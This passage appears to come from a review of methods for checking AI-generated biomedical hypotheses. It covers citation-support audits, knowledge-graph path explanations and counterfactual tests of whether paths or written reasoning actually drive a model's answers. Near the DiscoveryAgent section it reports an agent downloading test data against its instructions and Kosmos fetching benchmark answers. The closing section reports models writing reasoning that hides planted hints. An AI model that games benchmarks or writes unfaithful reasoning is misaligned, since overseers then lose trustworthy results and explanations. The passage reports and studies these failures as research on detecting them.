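Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case for checking results in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They were writing about clinical models, not discovery. A heat map may show that a model relied on one part of an X-ray, but not which feature there mattered, so doctors tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for. The explanation also only approximates the model, and nobody knows how closely it does so for a given patient. Ghassemi and her co-authors therefore recommend thorough testing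 on patients from the developers' own hospital and from other hospitals, because this directly measures whether the model works. They still consider explanations useful to developers looking for faults in a model as a whole.

Medicine has long accepted treatments on this basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

The main reply is that testing finds only the errors that the test data can reveal. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model from the 1990s that had learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their survival. Tests on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who relied on it to send asthmatics home could have killed them. The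 researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules. If the model had instead come with a plausible but unfaithful explanation about age and oxygen levels, they might not have thought to check asthma.

Discovery has a similar problem. Suppose a model favours drugs that appear in many papers and writes a sound mechanism for each one it proposes. Checking every step would find no errors, but it wouldn't reveal that the model had overlooked better drugs that few people have studied.

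The remedy that Ghassemi and her co-authors propose is also hard to apply to new hypotheses, because it requires many cases with known outcomes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) compares biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a candidate solution at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and settles only part of the question. A laboratory has to pick a few hypotheses before it has any results, so researchers who hold this view usually start by checking the individual steps against published work.

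### Existence, support and truth

"Checking a step" can mean three different things:

| Check | What it establishes | How someone would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The cited source is real | Look it up in PubMed |
| Support | The source contains the claim | Read the passage and compare it with the sentence |
| Truth | The claim is correct | Repeat the study, or test the claim on independent data |

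In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) draw a similar distinction for health information, but their last question is whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. A genuine and relevant source may be inadequate because it describes the wrong kind of patient.

A claim can cite a real paper that supports it and still fail the third check. In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark findings in cancer research and succeeded with six. A model that accurately cited the papers behind the other 47 would have passed the first two checks.

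The best evidence on whether cited sources support a model's claims comes from clinical questions, because discovery research has no audit of similar size. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that splits a model's answer into single statements and has a language model judge whether the cited web pages support each one. Across seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements.

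Web search mostly solves the problem of models citing sources that don't exist. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported in its summary of an earlier round of the work that four of five models had invented a significant share of their sources. A model that searches the web can cite pages it has found, but it may still attribute claims to them that they don't contain.

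The 30% is a rough figure, since the judge also makes mistakes. In the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of doctors 88% of the time. The doctors agreed with each other less often than that, but some of the "unsupported" verdicts may still be the judge's errors. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its error rate may not apply to current ones.

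In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) suggest that these mismatches arise because search tools often find papers by comparing embeddings, which mainly capture the topic. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" will return papers that mention both, whether they found that X works, found that it doesn't, or studied something else. They cite a chemistry agent, ChemCrow, that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts. Its claims could be true even when its citations didn't support them. They also cite an earlier evaluation in which the citation accuracy of research agents ranged from 40% to 80%.

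Developers can also use such checks to correct an answer before anyone reads it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a clinical system that compares each statement with source documents and revises those that fail. The check works without knowing how the model reached its answer. Small models gained more from the check than large ones.

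### Checking and rewriting an explanation: HGCR

Tyagin, Valipour and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical Hypothesis Explainability with Graph-Based Context Retrieval*, apply the idea to discovery. Their system, HGCR, takes two concepts that may be related, such as a gene and a drug, and produces an explanation of the link. A second program then checks the explanation and sends it back if it finds fault:

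1. HGCR searches a graph for the shortest paths between the two concepts, up to four edges long. Two concepts share an edge if they occur in the same abstract, even in different sentences. For the tests, Tyagin and colleagues froze the graph at 2021 and chose links that first appeared in 2022 or later.
2. A neural network ranks the paths. It learned from earlier discoveries to prefer a path if the abstracts that later reported the link mention all of its intermediates.
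3. A language model reads abstracts from the path's edges and describes how an indirect relationship between the two concepts might exist.
4. SemRep, the program that produced the triples in SemMedDB, extracts triples from the explanation.
5. AGATHA, an older system for generating hypotheses, checks each triple. A triple passes if AGATHA's own network already contains it. If not, AGATHA scores the pair of concepts, and the triple passes if its score is in the top 10% when compared with random pairs of a similar kind.
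6. When a triple fails, HGCR finds the abstract that probably led to the faulty sentence and replaces it with another from the same edge. The language model then writes a new explanation. This repeats until every sentence passes, or for at most five rounds.

The ranking in step 2 works fairly well. Its AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.705 for a search tool that matched abstracts to the two concepts without using paths.

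One published example of a checkable explanation concerns isavuconazole, an antifungal drug, and sunitinib, a cancer drug. The abstracts given to the model did not discuss the two together. The model wrote that isavuconazole moderately inhibits the enzyme CYP3A, that CYP3A breaks down sunitinib, and that stronger inhibitors such as ketoconazole raise the level of sunitinib in the body. It concluded that isavuconazole might do the same, and a study published in 2024 supports this. A pharmacologist could have checked each step before that study without knowing anything about the model.

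Another example shows the weakness of edges based on co-occurrence. The link between bupropion and *SLC6A3* is simple, because bupropion blocks the dopamine transporter, which the gene encodes. But one abstract on the path described a patient whose psoriasis got worse on bupropion, so the explanation includes a passage about psoriasis, with a note that this is not directly related to the gene.

Tyagin and colleagues tested the system on 106 pairs of concepts. The error rate is the share of extracted triples that fail AGATHA's check:

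| Model | No abstracts | Abstracts, no rewriting | Abstracts and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.012 | 0.045 | 0.021 |

Rewriting cut the error rate by more than half for all three models. However, the same AGATHA check both triggers the rewriting and determines the error rate. HGCR has the model rewrite an explanation until it passes this check, so the measured error rate was bound to fall. The result shows that the models can produce explanations that pass the check, but an independent measure would have to show whether the explanations became more accurate.

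Tyagin and colleagues do report such a measure, the similarity between each explanation and the abstracts that later reported the link. Supplying abstracts increased this similarity. For Phi-4, the overlap in biomedical terms rose from 0.070 to 0.085, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of terms. Rewriting then lowered it to 0.080. Scores also fell slightly for the other two models and on the two other similarity measures. These drops are small compared with the variation between pairs, so rewriting probably did little harm, but there is no sign that it brought the explanations closer to what researchers later published.

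Llama 70B, given no abstracts, had the lowest error rate in the table. Tyagin and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which includes papers from after 2021. The other two models were also trained on such papers, so freezing the graph did not limit the models to earlier knowledge. Tyagin and colleagues point to evidence that models tend to rely more on the text they receive than on their training data, but accept that this only partly solves the problem. Any triple already in AGATHA also passes automatically, so a model that sticks to textbook facts will score well, which may be another reason for the low rate. The test can therefore penalise an explanation for containing something new.

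AGATHA also never reads the abstracts, so it doesn't check whether they support the explanation. It estimates whether two concepts belong together, which is at best a substitute for checking truth. By design, about one random pair in ten would pass. Because AGATHA scores pairs of concepts, a triple with "activates" in place of "inhibits" would probably pass just as easily. When a sentence fails, HGCR picks the replacement abstract for its similarity to that sentence, although evidence against the claim might be more useful. Tyagin and colleagues acknowledge that this rule could reinforce early mistakes.

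### Whether well-supported hypotheses are more often true

All of this effort assumes that a hypothesis with well-supported steps is more likely to be true. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, tested that assumption with a benchmark called TruthHypo. Each of its 2,024 questions names a gene and either a chemical, a disease or another gene, and the model has to decide whether the relation between them is positive, negative or absent. The correct answers come from relations that first appeared in papers from 2024 onwards and were reported by more than one paper. The models' training data ended before 2024, so they could not remember the answers, as the models in the HGCR test might have done. The "absent" answers are less reliable because they mean only that the database contains no relation, so a model that correctly guessed an undiscovered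 relation would be marked wrong.

Xiong and colleagues then measured how well existing knowledge supports each hypothesis, with a program called KnowHD. A language model splits the hypothesis and its reasoning into single claims. For each claim, KnowHD retrieves relevant abstracts from before 2023, or the edges of a knowledge graph that join the entities in the claim, or both. A language model decides whether this material fully supports the claim. The groundedness of a hypothesis *h* is the share of its claims that pass:

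$$\mathrm{groundedness}(h)=\frac{1}{|C(h)|}\sum_{p\in C(h)}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{context}(p)\models p\big]$$

*C(h)* is the set of claims and *context(p)* is the material retrieved for claim *p*. The term in the sum is 1 if that material supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model generates four claims to support using benazepril for scarring of the lungs: benazeprilat inhibits ACE, ACE produces angiotensin II, angiotensin II promotes scarring, and benazepril will therefore slow the scarring. If the retrieved papers support the first three claims but not the last, the groundedness is 3/4, or 0.75. Adding four well-known facts about ACE would raise it to 7/8, or about 0.88, without making the hypothesis any more likely. The unsupported claim is also the only new one, so a score of 1 would suggest that somebody had already published the idea.

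Hypotheses with higher scores are nevertheless somewhat more likely to be true. GPT-4o-mini answered 61% of the questions about chemicals and genes correctly when it had both graph paths and papers to work from. Among its hypotheses with a groundedness above 80%, 73% were correct. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 40%. A laboratory could use the score to decide what to test first, but more than a quarter of the well-grounded hypotheses were wrong, partly because true steps don't always lead to a true conclusion.

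Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write five hypotheses for each question and kept the one with the highest groundedness. When the model had graph paths and papers, this raised average accuracy over all the questions from 60% to 63%, a small gain for checking every claim in five explanations. When the model had only its parametric knowledge, taking the most common of the five answers worked better than choosing by groundedness, at 62% compared with 60%.

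The score depends heavily on which sources KnowHD searches. For the same set of explanations about chemicals and genes, it found support for 45% of the claims in the knowledge graph, 67% in papers and 74% in the two combined. Many "unsupported" claims were therefore just missing from one of the sources. KnowHD also searches its whole collection for support, so a high score doesn't mean that a particular paper cited by the model supports the claim it is cited for.

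In a final test, GPT-4o-mini wrote free-form hypotheses, and two experts compared pairs in which one hypothesis had much higher groundedness than the other. They judged the better-grounded one more likely to be true 59% of the time. Xiong and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but 59% of 54 pairs is 32, and 54 coin tosses would produce 32 or more heads about one time in nine. Nobody had tested these hypotheses, so the experts' judgments were also opinions.

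### Research agents that cite every statement

Some systems now carry out whole research projects and attach a source to each statement they make. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Edison Scientific, also called Kosmos. Given a dataset and a goal, the system works for up to 12 hours, sending out agents to analyse the data and search the literature. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in its reports cites either a paper or a notebook containing the analysis code.

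A notebook is a better source than most explanations in this field. If a report gives a correlation of 0.6 and the notebook calculates it, a reader can see where the number came from and rerun the calculation, so the notebook is both faithful and verifiable for at least that number.

Mitchener and colleagues had scientists assess 102 statements from three reports, of which 79.4% were accurate. The counts in this table follow from the percentages they give:

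| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published papers | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The scientists ran their own analyses or literature searches without seeing the code or the papers that Kosmos had cited. The audit therefore tested whether statements were true more than whether their citations supported them, and a statement could count as accurate even if its citation was irrelevant. For the data analyses, "accurate" means that a second analysis gave the same result, not that the result would hold in other animals or patients.

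Interpretations did worst, although 19 statements are too few for a precise figure. Interpretations also matter most in a new hypothesis. One run used data from an experiment in which cooling protected the brains of mice from injury. Kosmos's results for the chemical changes matched the original researchers' almost exactly. It also concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data can't settle this, because they show the level of each chemical at one moment, not the rate at which cells produce it. Rerunning the code would reproduce the numbers without showing whether the conclusion was right.

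Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at the overall error rate about five of them would be wrong. The citations help a reader check each claim, but they don't show which ones are wrong. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can yet reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

Edison Scientific has since rebuilt the system. In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) describe a single agent that writes its own code and discusses the work with the user as it goes. They don't report a new audit, so the figures above apply to the older version. This kind of work is still difficult for newer models. On BixBench3, a benchmark of large computational biology tasks that Edison Scientific published in 2026, the best of 13 models had an average score of 0.48 out of 1. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, which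 gives a rough idea of the cost of checking an analysis by repeating it.

Other groups have tried to make checking easier. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, a program that compares an agent-written paper with its code and then runs the code to see whether the results match. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves every search, analysis and version of its code in an organised archive. A separate "audit agent", also a language model, can search the archive and answer questions about it.

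To test the archive, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's work on classifying stars, which is not a biomedical task, and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An audit agent using the model GPT-5.6-Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965, where 1 is perfect. When the agent read the report without the archive, its F1 was 0.268.

Auditors did less well with records from Kosmos. One altered claim gave the share of the data with a certain type of measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. A citation for every statement may therefore not be enough if the reader has to follow several more links to reach the number.

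People also found more errors with an audit agent, in a small test on a project about protein mutations. Eight reviewers had an hour to look for planted errors in a paper produced from DiscoveryAgent's work. The four who could use an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. Of the 33 problems reported by the reviewers with the agent, 19 did not match any planted error. Some of these may be genuine faults and others false alarms. Queen and colleagues stress that their experiment with altered claims measures how well auditors find errors in a record, not whether the science is correct. In both tests, the planted errors were mismatches between the text and the record, so a mistake that appeared in both the text and the record would have gone unnoticed.

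The archive also exposed a serious error that nobody had planted. An audit agent discovered that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data, against its instructions, while building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. Queen and colleagues went back to an earlier version, tightened the controls and repeated the later work. They also excluded Kosmos from the comparison because it had fetched the benchmark's answers from the internet.

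A reviewer who reran either model would have got the same high score and might have approved the claim. The fault was in how the system had reached its result, which people who hold this view usually set aside. But a log of the system's actions was enough to reveal the fault, without anyone having to trust the model's own account.

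## Does the answer depend on the graph path that is shown?

A log can show that a system put a knowledge-graph path into a language model's prompt, but not whether the path affected the answer. To test that, researchers change the path while keeping the question, instructions and model the same, and see whether the answer changes. The table shows the main ways to do this, using the benazepril path as an example.

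| Change | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the path | The prompt contains only the question | Whether the model needs the path |
| Shuffle the intermediates | Angiotensin II comes before benazeprilat | Whether the order matters, or only the names |
| Substitute another entity's facts | The prompt contains the path for an antibiotic | Whether the content matters, or only the presence of some facts |
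| Replace one entity | The last triple leads to asthma | Whether the answer follows the path or the model's memory |
| Hide the names | "Benazepril" becomes "Drug A" | Whether the model can manage without recalling the drug |

Deleting the path shows little if the model already knows the answer. A model that answers "hypertension" with the benazepril path in its prompt will almost certainly give the same answer without it. Suppose that a model can answer a share *m* of the questions from its parametric knowledge, and that the paths enable it to answer a share *u* of the rest. Deleting the paths then lowers its accuracy by

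$$\big[m+(1-m)\,u\big]-m=(1-m)\,u$$

If the model can answer 95% of the questions without paths, adding paths that supply the remaining answers raises accuracy by only 5 points. If it can answer 20%, the gain is 80 points. If it can answer all of them, the gain is zero, even if the model uses every path and a different path would have changed its answer. Replacing an entity in the path avoids this problem, because the path then leads to a different answer from the one the model would give without it.

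### Shuffled paths

Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026), in *HypoKG*, ran a test close to real discovery work. They merged three databases of human biochemistry into one graph and took 550 paths from it, each leading from an enzyme to a rare disease. For 94.5% of these enzyme-disease pairs, a PubMed search found no paper that mentions both, so a model is unlikely to have learned the link in training. It may still have learned a lot about the enzyme and the disease separately.

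Six language models each generated a hypothesis for every path under four conditions, 13,200 in total. Other language models scored them from 1 to 5 on five criteria. One criterion, "evidence proportionality", covers whether the strength of the claim matches the evidence the model received and, if it received a path, how well the model used it.

| What the model received | Total score (5–25) | Evidence proportionality (1–5) |
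|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 12.43 | 1.55 |
| Enzyme and disease | 16.68 | 2.58 |
| Full path, with instructions to focus on the most meaningful step | 15.14 | 2.81 |
| Full path, with instructions to interpret it first | 14.96 | 2.78 |

The models got their highest total scores when given only the two names. They did better on evidence proportionality with the full path, and three human experts who rated 55 of the paths without knowing the conditions saw a larger difference, with scores of 3.48 and 3.18 for the full path and 2.11 for the names alone. But the instructions differed as well as the path. The prompt with two names told the model to connect the enzyme to that disease, while one of the full-path prompts told it not to feel pressure to do so if the path suggested a stronger claim.

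The shuffling test avoids this problem because it keeps the prompt the same. Okonkwo and colleagues rearranged the intermediates in the 518 paths that had at least three, leaving the enzyme and the disease in place. The table shows evidence proportionality for the prompt that asked for the most meaningful step, and its last column shows the fall for the other prompt.

| Model | Original path | Shuffled path | Fall | Fall, other prompt |
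|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.40 | 2.29 | 1.11 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.07 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| MedGemma-27B | 3.03 | 2.17 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.59 | 1.74 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 2.75 | 2.05 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| BioMistral-7B | 1.94 | 1.74 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Novelty scores hardly changed. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that the stronger models use the intermediate steps and that BioMistral-7B, a small biomedical model, does not. The numbers fit this conclusion, but every model scored between 1.7 and 2.4 after shuffling, and BioMistral was already in that range before, so its score had less room to fall.

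It is less clear that the path produced the hypotheses, because the test measures their judged quality, not their content. The judge's prompt also includes the path, and the paper doesn't specify whether this was the original or the shuffled version. If it was the shuffled one, a model could write the same hypothesis both times and still score lower, because a sensible hypothesis would no longer match the path. If it was the original, the lower scores mean that the hypotheses changed, but not necessarily that they followed the new path. The models were prompted to ignore weak steps, so they might have discarded a shuffled path and written from memory, which would also lower their scores for using the path.

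Shuffling can also introduce false statements. If the relations stay in place, the shuffled benazepril path might contain the false triple "benazepril, has metabolite, angiotensin II". A model could react to such statements without having followed the original steps in sequence.

Looking for the path's intermediates in the hypothesis isn't enough either, because a model can supply them from memory. One of the paper's worked examples is a path from the gene *CDO1* through *AGXT* to primary hyperoxaluria type 1, a rare disease that damages the kidneys. The sample hypothesis for a model that was given only the endpoints also mentions *AGXT*, since faults in that gene cause the disease. Hypotheses written from full paths named about a third of the intermediates. Okonkwo and colleagues don't give the figure for hypotheses written from the endpoints alone, which would have shown how many intermediates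 the models supply without the path.

The test therefore gives good evidence that a path affects what the stronger models write, but weaker evidence that it determines the mechanism they propose. Comparing the two hypotheses for each pair would test this more directly. If the original path leads a model to propose that an enzyme acts through one metabolite, a path through a different metabolite should lead it to propose that one instead.

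### Hidden names and invented drugs

Researchers can also make it harder for the model to use its memory. *BioMedReasoner*, a 2025 paper on PrimeKG, describes a system that finds paths between genes and inflammatory bowel disease, and between the genes and their biological functions. A language model then uses these paths to assess each gene as a drug target, without seeing the gene's name. The paper presents this as a proof of concept that paths can support biological reasoning.

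Even when a gene's name is hidden, its functions can identify it almost as well, particularly for well-studied genes like those in this test, which included *IL17A* and the JAK family. Drugs that block JAK proteins are approved treatments for ulcerative colitis, but in a 2012 trial an antibody against the *IL17A* protein failed to help patients with Crohn's disease. A model that identified the genes could draw on both results. Having the model assess each gene with and without its name would show how much the name contributed.

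Clinical exam questions provide clearer evidence about memory, although they don't involve new hypotheses. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) used a graph engine they develop to give four OpenAI models facts from PrimeKG. On the MedQA exam, the facts changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points in either direction. The searches usually returned something, so a lack of facts doesn't explain the result.

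They then invented drugs and diseases that no model could have read about. Without the graph, the models chose the right option 21–23% of the time, about what guessing would achieve with four options. With it, they were right at least 98.7% of the time. Another test mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones:

| Facts | Accuracy without the graph | Accuracy with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 100% | 100% |
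| Invented | 22.5–32.5% | 100% |

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only if the model has not learned the decisive fact and cannot infer it. Their tests with invented facts support the main idea, but "only" is probably too strong for public graphs in general. In Abdullahi and colleagues' tests, paths from the public graph Hetionet clearly improved two Llama models' answers about drug interactions and repurposing. Those models may have learned less about these relations than the OpenAI models had about the medicine covered in exams. The questions about invented drugs were simple lookups, which a program without a language model answered perfectly. They therefore show that models will use a new fact when given it, but not that models can follow a long mechanism.

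A model may know even a recent discovery. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models' training had ended. Without a graph, the models still matched about 84% of the conditions to the right drug. Many of the drugs' names contain clues to what they treat, as "-pril" does in benazepril. A name ending in "-drostat", for example, suggests a drug for high blood pressure. The name of pivekimab sunirine, a drug for a rare blood cancer, has no such clue, and the models identified it in only one of 12 attempts. Testing only drugs newer than the model is therefore not enough to rule out memory and inference from names.

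### Wrong facts in general-knowledge questions

The most controlled experiments use general-knowledge questions, not biomedical ones. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026), six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Each prompt contained 50 triples, including those on the path to the answer. The paper scores answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

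Canedo first replaced the triples that were not on the path with triples about unrelated entities. This changed F1 by only 0.003 in the four models tested. Replacing the whole set with another question's triples had a large effect, so the models depended on the relevant facts and not just on having a graph in the prompt. The size of the effect varied with the instructions:

| Triples in the prompt | Model must use only these facts | Model may use its own knowledge too |
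|---|---|---|
| The right ones | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The 0.299 comes from a slightly different prompt, which asked the model to answer to the best of its knowledge.

The 0.231 is the important figure for explanations, because the correct answers behind it appeared next to facts about something else. Canedo separated the questions that the models could answer without a graph from those they couldn't. With the wrong triples, F1 was 0.551 on the first group and 0.006 on the second, so nearly all the remaining correct answers came from parametric knowledge. If a system displayed the supplied triples as its explanation, they would be unrelated to these answers.

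The models also scored slightly lower with wrong triples than with no triples (0.231 and 0.299). The wrong triples may have interfered with the models' memory, but the different prompt could account for some or all of the gap. GPT-5, however, scored a little higher with the wrong triples than with none (0.387 and 0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the wrong ones.

The no-triples row shows that a deletion test can easily mislead. Under the strict instruction, models that knew an answer mostly didn't give it, because the prompt contained no facts to base it on. A large drop after deleting a path may therefore mean that the model followed its instructions, not that it lacked the knowledge. Canedo originally compared answers given with triples under the strict instruction to answers given without triples by a model that was free to use its memory. In that comparison, the graph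 seemed to make answers worse on questions that needed three or more steps. Canedo retracts that result because the two prompts differed.

### Replacing the answer in the graph

A wrong set of triples usually doesn't point to any particular answer. In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered the graph so that it does. They built five graphs for each of 4,028 general-knowledge questions, keeping the question and the four answer options the same. In their example, the question is which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. The intact graph leads from Paris to France to the euro, and an altered one leads to the French franc.

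The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-35B when it received the graph for every question:

| Version of the graph | Answer that counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The true answer | 60.9% |
| A necessary triple removed | "Insufficient information" | 54.6% |
| Similar but irrelevant entities added | The true answer | 59.3% |
| Hubs added | The true answer | 59.9% |
| Answer replaced with another entity | The replacement | 42.4% |

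The last row is the best evidence here that a path can determine an answer. In 42% of cases, the model gave the false answer that the altered graph supported, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. But it followed the altered graph less often than the intact one, which suggests that it sometimes answered from memory instead.

Pham and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which questions the model could answer without the graph. They left the graph out for these questions, which made up 68% of the total. Accuracy with the intact graph fell by only 1.4 points, from 60.9% to 59.5%. With the replaced answer, it fell by 9.7 points. An ordinary deletion test would have shown that the graph hardly mattered for these questions, even though the graph would have changed the model's answer to some of them.

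The row with a missing triple is less reliable. About 99% of those graphs contained "Unknown entity", so the model could have relied on that label without checking whether the path was complete. In another test, Pham and colleagues added guidance about which facts were relevant. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.4% on the graphs with a missing triple but improved on the other versions. The model was apparently more likely to answer when it had relevant facts, whether or not they formed a complete path. This could easily happen with a new drug hypothesis, since a large graph will usually contain something relevant to both the drug and the disease.

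### Right answers with wrong paths

Some studies leave the path unchanged and check whether it supports the correct answer it accompanies. *Beyond Reachability* (Ling et al., 2026) does this for biomedical questions based on PrimeKG. One question is which diseases are associated with the proteins that the cancer drug imatinib targets. A path from imatinib through the protein ABL1 to chronic myeloid leukaemia supports that disease as an answer. Another path reaches the same disease through a contraindication (a reason not to use a drug) instead of a target protein, so it doesn't support the answer.

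Ling and colleagues compared four systems, and annotators who didn't know which system had chosen a path judged whether it supported the answer. The simplest system answered 64% of questions correctly, but 40% of its correct answers came with an invalid path. The full system answered 77% correctly, and 22% of its correct answers came with an invalid path. When both a valid and an invalid path led to the same correct disease, the simplest system chose the valid one 49% of the time, no better than chance, while the full system chose it 81% of the time.

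In this system, even a valid path may not have produced the answer. The program displays the path whose relations best fit the question, but it ranks the answers using all the paths it found for each disease, along with features of the text. Ling and colleagues therefore warn against treating the paths as causal explanations.

A model can also answer correctly when its path ends at the wrong entity. In *The Path Matters*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) gave small language models general-knowledge questions and had them search a graph, keep one path and then write an answer. Qwen3 8B answered 70% of the questions correctly, but its path ended at the right entity for only 55%, so for at least 15% it was right although its path ended elsewhere. The gap was similar for the two other models. Some of these paths may have passed through the right entity and continued too far, but Hernandez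 and colleagues think that writing the answer can hide failures in the search.

Older models had the same problem. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) matched such models' written steps with triples in Freebase, another general-knowledge graph. The models scored about 16 points higher for correct answers than for valid paths. Some of the gap comes from the matching, which missed about 16% of the valid chains in a human-checked sample. Nguyen and colleagues also asked models to tell valid paths from ones with wrong entities, shuffled triples or facts about another question. The models had the most trouble with shuffled triples, so a model that doesn't react to shuffling may have failed to detect it.

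Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, propose a measure that separates answers taken from a graph from remembered ones. Their knowledge-grounded rate gives each answer a weight *w*: 1 if it came entirely from a query to the graph, 0.5 if the model chose among the results using its own knowledge, and 0 if the model answered from memory. They then multiply the average weight by the usual accuracy score:

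$$\mathrm{KGR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i,\qquad \text{Faithful-F1}=\mathrm{KGR}\times\mathrm{F1}$$

On one set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4.1-mini without a graph scored an F1 of 47.7 out of 100. Its knowledge-grounded rate and Faithful-F1 were both 0, compared with 90.4% and 70.5 for Liu and colleagues' system.

The rate is useful for identifying systems that fall back on memory. But it only describes the route a system took, and nobody altered the graph to see whether the answers changed. A model that has memorized an answer could select relations that lead to it, and the answer would still count as fully grounded. Multiplying two averages also loses information. If half the answers are right and half come from the graph, the product is 0.25 whether the right answers came from the graph or from memory.

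### When a path is the cause of a hypothesis

For some systems, the design shows whether the answer depends on the path. KGML-xDTD does not use the paths to make its predictions, while Himmelstein and colleagues' system uses them directly to calculate its score. In HypoKG and TESSERA, the prompt or the user supplies both endpoints, so the path can influence the proposed mechanism but not the choice of disease. Experiments are necessary for systems like K-Paths, where a language model receives the paths as input.

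For those systems, we can reasonably call a path the cause of an answer if a specific change to the path produces the corresponding change in the answer. A fall in quality is weaker evidence, because any confusing prompt can make a model do worse. Suppose that in one path, Drug A decreases the activity of an enzyme, the enzyme produces a hormone, and the hormone promotes scarring of the lungs. The model proposes Drug A as a treatment. If "decreases" is changed to "increases", the path implies that Drug A makes the scarring worse. A model that relies on the path should then stop proposing the drug. If it still recommends the drug, its answer must have some other basis.

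Benazepril would be a poor choice for this test because the model's memory and the original path agree, so nobody can tell which one produced the answer. If a researcher reverses a step, the path contradicts a well-known fact, and the model might reasonably reject it. That wouldn't show what the same model does with a new hypothesis, where it has no established answer to recall. Experts have already written down the mechanisms of well-known drugs, which makes these drugs convenient to test but also the least suitable for showing whether a model uses a path.

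A better experiment would use links between drugs and diseases that researchers first reported after the models' training ended. Each model would be tested under identical instructions with the original path, a version with a reversed relation, a version with an intermediate from a similar drug, and no path. Half the prompts would use real names and half would use codes, including codes for any intermediates that could identify the drug. The researchers would also run every prompt several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

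People who didn't know which version the model had received would then record which disease it proposed, whether it said the drug should help or harm, and which intermediate it said a laboratory should test. If these answers changed with the path much more often than between repeated runs of the same prompt, the path would probably be the cause. The coded prompts would show whether the model can reason from a path, and the named ones would show whether it still does so when it could use its memory instead. A model might reason from the path only when the names are replaced with codes. Since real users type the names, the path on their screen would then be a poor guide to why the model made its proposal.

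## Does the answer depend on the reasoning that is written?

A graph path is part of the prompt, so a researcher can replace it before the model answers. Written reasoning is harder to test because the model produces it together with the answer. Researchers mostly either add a hint that is likely to sway the model and check whether the reasoning mentions it, or remove or alter a step and check whether the answer changes. Most of the evidence comes from exam and quiz questions, many of them medical, where a change of answer is easy to detect.

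### Planted hints

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the example questions of multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions, even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt and tested two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

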